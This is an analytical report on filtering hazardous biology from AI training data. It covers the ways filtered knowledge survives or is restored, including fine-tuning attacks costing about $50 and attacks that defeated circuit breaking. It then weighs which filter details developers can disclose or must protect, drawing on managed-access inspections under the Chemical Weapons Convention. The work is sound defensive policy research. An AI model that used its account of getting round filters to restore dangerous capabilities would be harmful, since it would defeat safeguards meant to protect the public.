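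Hazardous content can survive an honest filter in several ways, and the evidence is much better for some of them than for others.

### Passages inside harmless documents

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous biology because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities. In their corpus of educational web pages, only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, while 37% were more than 10% medical. The remaining 40% contained some medical tokens, but no more than 10%.

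A filter that judges whole documents handles such pages badly. The team's document classifier flagged 18% of the corpus, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Deleting them would discard a lot of harmless text and still leave stray medical passages in other documents. GPT-2 learned some French from scraps in its training data, which suggests that a model can learn from fragments like these.

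Token filtering deals with the passages directly. To compare the two methods, Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and calculated a compute slowdown for each:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on document-filtered data predicted medical papers about as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. When medical tokens were replaced with a blank marker instead, an unfiltered model could match the filtered one with less than 1/7,000 of the compute.

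The models also gave different answers when asked how adults get botulism. The unfiltered model correctly gave food contaminated with a particular bacterium as the cause. The document-filtered model still linked botulism to food but named the wrong bacteria. One of the token-filtered models gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as the causes.

The 7,000-fold slowdown is based on how well a model predicts text, which is only a rough guide to what someone could do with its help. An attacker also wouldn't necessarily need 7,000 times as much effort to restore the knowledge. When the researchers retrained the largest models on medical text, the token-filtered one needed about nine times as many tokens as the document-filtered one to catch up with the unfiltered model.

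Token filtering complicates some checks of the data. One version leaves flagged tokens in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them, so a virology paper stays in the dataset word for word. The developer couldn't produce an exclusion proof for that paper, even if the filter had worked perfectly. The developer would also need to commit to a record of the flagged tokens and prove that the model wasn't trained to predict them.

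### Paraphrases, translations and synthetic text

A filter, especially a keyword list, can miss hazardous content expressed in unfamiliar words. Liu and colleagues found in an experiment that a model can learn a text from slightly different versions of it. There is less evidence on translations, partly because audits such as Mendu and colleagues' covered only English.

Synthetic text can bring back content that the filter removed. Suppose a developer deletes a protocol for growing a dangerous bacterium but keeps a textbook chapter on the same species. It then uses another company's unfiltered model to expand the chapter into a detailed tutorial for its training data. The tutorial may include steps that the model memorized from the protocol. Any proof that the original protocol is absent from the training data would still be valid.

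There is a realistic risk that synthetic text will reintroduce hazardous content after filtering, since Reflection AI used other companies' models to write tutorials and worked solutions for Beam. A developer can reduce this risk by filtering the synthetic text too, or by generating it with a model trained on filtered data.

O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite papers on weapons-relevant biology to include false information, hoping that this would make filtered models harder to retrain. Unexpectedly, training on the rewritten papers often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. The researchers suspect that the papers mainly helped the models exploit shortcuts in the test, so this is only weak evidence that synthetic text restores real knowledge.

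### Data added at another stage

Rathi and Radford found that starting the filter 40% of the way through training, rather than at the beginning, made it about ten times less effective in models with up to 521 million parameters.

A gap in filtering late in training can be just as damaging. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes models trained on 315 billion tokens without any viral proteins. Further training on about 1.3 billion tokens of the missing proteins, or 0.4% of the original amount, restored nearly all the lost performance. Language models may behave differently, but a developer that filters its web crawl and then adds an unfiltered collection of scientific papers at midtraining could accidentally undo much of the filtering's effect.

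### How much the missed documents matter

Measuring the effect of the hazardous documents a filter misses requires an experiment in which researchers know how much it missed. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) ran a small experiment of this kind in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, treated Spanish as the unwanted knowledge, and varied the share of Spanish stories that the filter missed. The filter's effect dropped quickly when it missed even a few.

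In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a much leakier filter on more realistic subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. They trained an 800-million-parameter model on data in which only half of the documents had labels, so the filter missed the rest. Removing half of the documents had very little effect, as the model did as well on the filtered subjects as an unfiltered one that had completed 85% of its training.

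About 20 million tokens on each subject got through. If a frontier developer's corpus held a billion tokens of hazardous biology (an invented figure), a filter with 98% recall would also leave 20 million. The larger corpus would dilute those tokens, but a larger model may learn more from each document. A developer should therefore report an estimate of the amount left as well as the filter's recall.

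### Knowledge inferred from general science

A model might also work out hazardous facts from permitted ones, in which case even a perfect filter would not be enough.

Protein models provide some evidence that filtering removes most, but not all, of the skill that depends on hazardous data. As they grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered models became much better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Models that had seen no viral proteins made 36% of that improvement, so some of the skill came from other kinds of protein. Further training on non-viral data closed part of the remaining gap. However, removing only certain families of virus reduced performance mostly on those families.

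Language models can also combine scattered clues. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) summarizes earlier experiments in which models learned a concept from training examples that each identified it only partly, much as a person could identify an unnamed city from its distances to several others. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o used facts about fictional chatbots to infer which one had produced certain examples. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this ability.

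These puzzles are much easier than reconstructing a laboratory method, which may depend on experimental results that nobody could deduce. Even so, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that safe data can support a harmful task. They also dispute how much of the *Deep Ignorance* models' resistance to retraining came from filtering.

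So far, filtering has become more effective as models grow, a trend Roland and colleagues observed up to 5 billion parameters. They suspect that small models do fairly well on a removed subject mainly because they have learned how language works in general, while larger models gain more from text on the subject itself. But frontier models are far larger, and Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if such models can learn a dangerous ability from the few examples that filtering misses. The GPT-4o results are another reason to be cautious about extrapolating from small models.

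### When the user supplies the knowledge

Filtering can remove hazardous knowledge from a model without removing its ability to use that knowledge when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, designed to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but easy with it. Their filtered models did well when given the abstract.

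A search tool could supply such a passage automatically. A claim that "the model lacks knowledge of dangerous viruses" could then be true of the weights but misleading about the product, which might answer questions about those viruses by searching for them.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the search tool directly, so the model would probably add little. This is a good reply when the answer is in one readable abstract, but it is weaker when a user needs help finding the right papers, understanding them and combining their results. Rathi and Radford still see an advantage in filtering closed models, because a filtered model would have to reason at length about the unfamiliar subject, which would give the developer's monitoring systems more text to inspect. This advantage doesn't extend to models with open weights.

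Circuit breaking, the post-training treatment the team also tested, did stop models from using the abstracts, but none of the defenses tested withstood an attack that combined supplied passages with fine-tuning.

### What each check could detect

| Source of the knowledge | Exclusion proofs for known papers | Auditor reading samples | Tests of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage in a harmless document | No | Yes, if she reads the whole document | Yes |
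| Paraphrase or translation | Rarely | Yes, if she knows the language | Yes |
| Synthetic text | No | Yes, if her sample includes it | Yes |
| Unfiltered later stage | Only with a commitment for that stage | Only with access to that stage | Yes |
| Inference from general science | No | No | Yes |
| Prompt or search tool | No | No | Only if the tester supplies documents too |

Testing does better in the last column, but a "yes" there means only that a good test could reveal the knowledge, not where it came from. If a test did reveal it, the developer would need to examine the data to learn whether to lower the filter's threshold, replace the synthetic tutorials or filter another stage. If none of these changes helped, the model may have inferred the knowledge, and better filtering might not fix that.

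Exclusion proofs catch the least because they cover particular documents, and most of these routes involve other documents. Proofs that a classifier scored every document would catch more if they covered synthetic text and every stage of training. A classifier that scores each passage would also be less likely to miss a dangerous paragraph in a long, harmless report.

Developers could cover several of the routes in their public statements and confidential reports by also stating whether the filter judged documents or passages, whether it ran on synthetic text, whether the model that wrote that text was trained on filtered data, and whether they tested the released model both with and without a search tool. This would take a paragraph and reveal no search terms.

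### An experiment that could settle the question

The most informative experiment would have outsiders test filtered and unfiltered models at frontier scale, with a known number of hazardous documents left after filtering. For safety, the researchers could substitute a harmless subject, such as an obscure soil bacterium. They would collect 10,000 documents about it and train otherwise identical models on 0, 20, 200, 2,000 or all 10,000. The testers would write their own questions without knowing which model was which.

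If the model trained on none of the hazardous documents scored very low, and scores rose gradually as more were let through, an auditor's estimate of how many hazardous documents the filter missed would be a useful guide to a model's hazardous knowledge. If the model trained on none of them scored nearly as well as the unfiltered one, it would have inferred the subject from general science, and a list of removed documents would be very weak evidence of what the model had not learned. If scores jumped sharply after only 20 documents were let through, the data would matter, but 98% recall would be far too low.

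Five frontier training runs, one for each level of filtering, would be extremely expensive. A developer could get much of the same information from a single run by choosing 50 harmless subjects and randomly assigning ten to each level. The model's knowledge of the ten unfiltered subjects would be the baseline. Filtering might not affect harmless subjects exactly as it affects weapons-relevant biology, but the result would come from a frontier-scale model.

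Moonshot's comparison of two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro is the closest commercial example so far, but the company ran it without outside involvement and varied only the later stages of training.

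## How much about a filter must stay secret?

Outsiders could run such tests only if a developer told them a lot about its filter, and developers want to keep much of that information secret. People who favor public disclosure want developers to publish most of it. Those who prefer confidential reports, inspections or cryptographic proofs accept more of the developers' case for secrecy, and look for ways to check a claim without publishing the details behind it.

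### Details that could guide an attacker

Someone who wants to undo a filter needs suitable texts and the computing power to retrain the model on them. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* puts the computing cost of retraining one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models at about $50, if the attacker already has the texts. O'Brien and colleagues expect that collecting them could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts. A developer that published the documents its filter removed would give attackers those texts for free.

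A list of the flagged documents' titles would be nearly as useful to an attacker, and more useful the more precise the filter. The hypothetical filter in the first section flagged 10,000 documents in a corpus of a million, and 900 of the flagged documents were hazardous. About one in 11 entries on its list would therefore be hazardous, compared with one in 1,000 documents in the whole corpus.

An attacker with the classifier could make a similar list from any collection of text, including a public archive of scientific papers. Thiel found child abuse images with the help of LAION's published scores, and a criminal could have done the same.

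Keyword lists reveal less. O'Brien and colleagues printed a random 100 of their 6,178 terms, which include "coronaviruses", "memory B cells" and the name of a routine laboratory enzyme. They kept a term if weapons-relevant papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in their labelled biology papers, which means many of the terms are also common in harmless research. A list that ranked terms by how strongly each was associated with dangerous work would be a much better guide to that work.

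Much of the material is already public. The papers behind this filter came from PubMed, a free database of biomedical research, and a trained virologist could find them without help. The list would mainly help people who don't know what to look for. That is still a good reason to keep the list private, because developers worry particularly about AI helping people without specialist training.

### What a competitor could learn

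xAI made the case for trade secrecy in court when it challenged AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries. In xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company claims trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes and its methods for cleaning them. It argues that a model is only as good as its data, so rivals that learned its sources would rush to acquire the ones they lacked. The size of the datasets would help them find those gaps, and the cleaning methods would show which data xAI thinks improves its models most. Consumers, it says, care far more about how well a model performs.

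This argument is reasonable for quality filters, but a filter for hazardous biology is meant to remove an ability, so a rival that copied it wouldn't get a more capable model. A method that removes the hazard and keeps nearly all the useful biology would have commercial value, but a rival would need the classifier and its training examples to copy it, not just the knowledge that the filter removed 1% of documents.

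Hattingh (2026) similarly argues in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that if xAI had invented a new filtering rule, it could still disclose that it filters its data without revealing the rule. Hattingh also concedes that disclosure to regulators might meet some of the public interest in this information. The EU template and the AI Act's confidentiality rules already protect trade secrets, and courts have let opposing parties inspect training data under protective orders. A valid trade secret therefore justifies limiting who sees a detail, but not keeping it from everyone.

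In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block California's AB 2013 and objected to xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). An appeals court heard the case on November 18 and had not published a decision ten days later (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). One of the appeal judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. AB 2013 doesn't clearly set that limit, because it calls for a "high-level summary" without defining the term.

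Some of xAI's competitors publish what it calls secret. Reflection AI published the number of tokens left after each main step in preparing Beam's web data, so it is hard to see how disclosing a single percentage for a biology filter would ruin xAI. Still, one company's choice to publish doesn't invalidate another's trade secret, and a company that gives its weights away may have less to protect.

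### What a plaintiff could use

O'Brien and colleagues say companies keep quiet about pretraining partly because of the risk of copyright suits. Publishing a list of removed documents would expose a developer to that risk even though the model never learned from them, because the developer had to copy each document before filtering it out. A publisher that found articles from its subscription journal on the list would have evidence of the copying.

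Reporting safety figures carries a different legal risk. If a developer reports that its filter missed 7% of hazardous test documents and someone later uses the model in an attack, the victims' lawyers would probably quote that figure. They would have no such figure to quote if the developer had never measured its filter, so fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from measuring. Lawmakers could reduce this fear by protecting honest measurements, as California's SB 53 already does for reasonable statements made in good faith.

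### Five facts that a developer could publish

The developer should name the field it filtered, because a label such as "weapons-relevant biology" doesn't help an attacker make a weapon. It should leave out detailed lists of agents and laboratory steps, which might. The label could reveal that the filter did not cover chemistry, for example, but an attacker could learn that by asking the model.

Naming the category is riskier for specialized models of proteins or DNA. The removed sequences are in public databases, already sorted by virus, so anyone who knows which viruses a developer left out can download their sequences and retrain the model on them. In the protein study, the most expensive recovery cost $47 to $79 in computing time. Even so, the developers of two such models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, disclosed that they had excluded viral data, which anyone planning to misuse a biology model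 would probably have guessed.

Publishing the category of removed content can also help readers recognize censorship. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* warns that data filters can suppress any unwanted information, and cites a report that Chinese AI companies use keyword lists to remove "problematic" content. If a developer says only that it removed "harmful" material, readers can't tell whether this included political writing.

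None of the reasons for secrecy applies to which training stages a filter covered. A company can say that its filter ran at both pretraining and post-training without revealing how it divided its data between them, which Hattingh suggests might be a trade secret.

A developer can publish the percentage of data its filter removed without disclosing the size of the corpus or naming a single source. A breakdown by source could reveal both, so one rounded figure for each training stage is enough. The figure would also help readers notice if a developer loosened its filter between versions. When O'Brien and colleagues raised their classifier's threshold from 0.0105 to 0.5, the share of annealing documents they removed fell from about 5% to 2%.

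An attacker who learns that a filter's measured recall is 98% knows that some documents got through, but not which ones, and learns little about how the filter works. The main reason to withhold the figure is therefore legal risk. That concern has some merit, but readers need this number more than any other on the list. The developer should publish it with a description of the test set, but not the test documents.

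The company should disclose whether it trained an unfiltered comparison model and, if so, how much the filtered and unfiltered models' scores differ. Neither disclosure reveals hazardous knowledge or a trade secret. The company might prefer to hide a small difference to avoid embarrassment, but that doesn't justify keeping it secret.

Some other details would help a checker but need more protection:

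| Detail | Reason to restrict it | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall for each type of document | Could show which kinds of text the filter misses | Regulator and auditor; the public once the developer has fixed the problem |
| Data sources and their proportions | Trade secrets and copyright | Regulator and auditor |
| Full keyword list and classifier | Could help people find hazardous papers | Auditor, on the developer's premises |
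| Weights of a powerful unfiltered model | The model may have the hazardous knowledge | Trusted testers, on the developer's computers |
| Removed documents or their titles | Could guide an attacker, and show what the developer copied | A few vetted specialists |

The five public facts are what Shen and colleagues call documentation, as opposed to access to the data. Documentation is the least revealing kind of disclosure, but it is extremely hard to verify from the trained model alone. Auditors would therefore still need to see some of the restricted details even if a developer published the five facts.

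### What researchers published and held back

O'Brien and colleagues published all five facts. They also released their filtering code, the instructions they gave the language model that extracted the terms, and the weights of both the filtered and the unfiltered models. They even disclosed that almost all their labelled examples were scientific papers, and that the classifier might therefore miss the same knowledge in a lecture or an exam. To reduce this problem, they had a language model rewrite papers in those forms and added the results to the training examples.

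The filter's developers withheld the documents it removed, "in an abundance of caution". This gives limited protection because anyone who registers can download the collection of papers used to build the filter, though registration does leave a record of who asked.

EleutherAI explains that it could be so open because it filtered stand-in knowledge that isn't dangerous in itself. The unfiltered model was also weaker than other open models already available. A frontier developer that filtered dangerous material would have good reason to be less open with the documents, the classifier and the weights, but the five facts would be no more dangerous to publish.

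Chen and colleagues at Anthropic described their method and results but left out the share of documents they removed and their list of names associated with weapons. They didn't explain either omission, though the list would presumably be dangerous to publish.

The researchers in the protein study described exactly which groups of viruses they removed and how. They withheld the model weights, the filtered data and the fine-tuning code as an information hazard, meaning information that could help someone cause harm. All three teams explained how they filtered but held back at least some of the material an attacker could use directly.

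### How chemical weapons inspectors check secret sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows a member state to request an inspection of a site in another member state that it suspects of violating the treaty. The site might be a military base or a commercial plant with secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. Inspectors and the host country therefore negotiate what the inspectors may see, an arrangement called managed access. The treaty's Verification Annex lists several ways to protect secrets, and most have a close equivalent for a data filter:

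| At a chemical site | For a data filter |
|---|---|
| Cover sensitive equipment and remove papers from offices | Hide the names of data suppliers and the proportions of the mixture |
| Analyze samples only for chemicals relevant to the treaty | Run the auditor's test documents and report only which ones the filter caught |
| Let inspectors choose some of the buildings to enter | Let the auditor choose batches of data to examine |
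| In exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain areas | Let one or two vetted biologists read the removed documents |

Chemical weapons inspectors can run their analysis equipment in a "blinded" mode, which reports only matches with a database of relevant chemicals. This lets a company show that a tank contains no nerve agent without revealing the formula of its new pesticide. Similarly, EleutherAI and OpenMined let an evaluator's program search a private dataset and released only a summary of the results.

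The treaty also requires a host country that covers a machine or closes a room to make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that what it is hiding is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of the cover, for example, or let inspectors look in from the doorway. Under the same rule, an AI developer that refused to show its classifier would have to offer another test, such as running the classifier on documents the auditor brought.

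Filters would be harder to inspect than chemical plants. The Chemical Weapons Convention has agreed lists of chemicals, but there is no equivalent list of hazardous papers, and a developer could replace a dataset far more easily than a state could move a plant.

The record of managed access is also incomplete. Inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to chemical plants, but no member state requested one of these special inspections in the treaty's first 25 years, so the rules have barely been tested against a government determined to hide a violation. They are better evidence that inspectors and companies can agree on how to protect commercial secrets than that inspectors would catch such a government.

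### Evidence that could settle the dispute

A disclosure standard would resolve much of the disagreement by listing each detail about a filter and who may see it. Biosecurity specialists should decide which details are hazardous, because a developer deciding alone could call anything embarrassing a hazard. The five facts would be public by default, and a developer that wanted to withhold one would have to identify the specific harm publication would cause. General statements about competition would not be enough.

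The standard would also need evidence about harm, which is scarce. Nobody appears to have documented a case in which published details of a filter helped someone obtain dangerous knowledge or get around the filter. This is only mildly reassuring, because O'Brien and colleagues published their details as recently as August 2025, and about small models, and an attacker who used such details would have no reason to say so. A regulator could keep a confidential record of suspected cases and review the standard when one appeared.

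Researchers could also test the risk directly by building a filter for a harmless subject and asking three groups of biology students to find the most useful laboratory papers on it. The first group would have only a search engine, the second would also get the five facts, and the third would get both the facts and the full keyword list. If the five facts didn't help the students find the papers faster, developers would have little basis for calling those facts hazardous. If the keyword list didn't help either, the standard could make the list public too.
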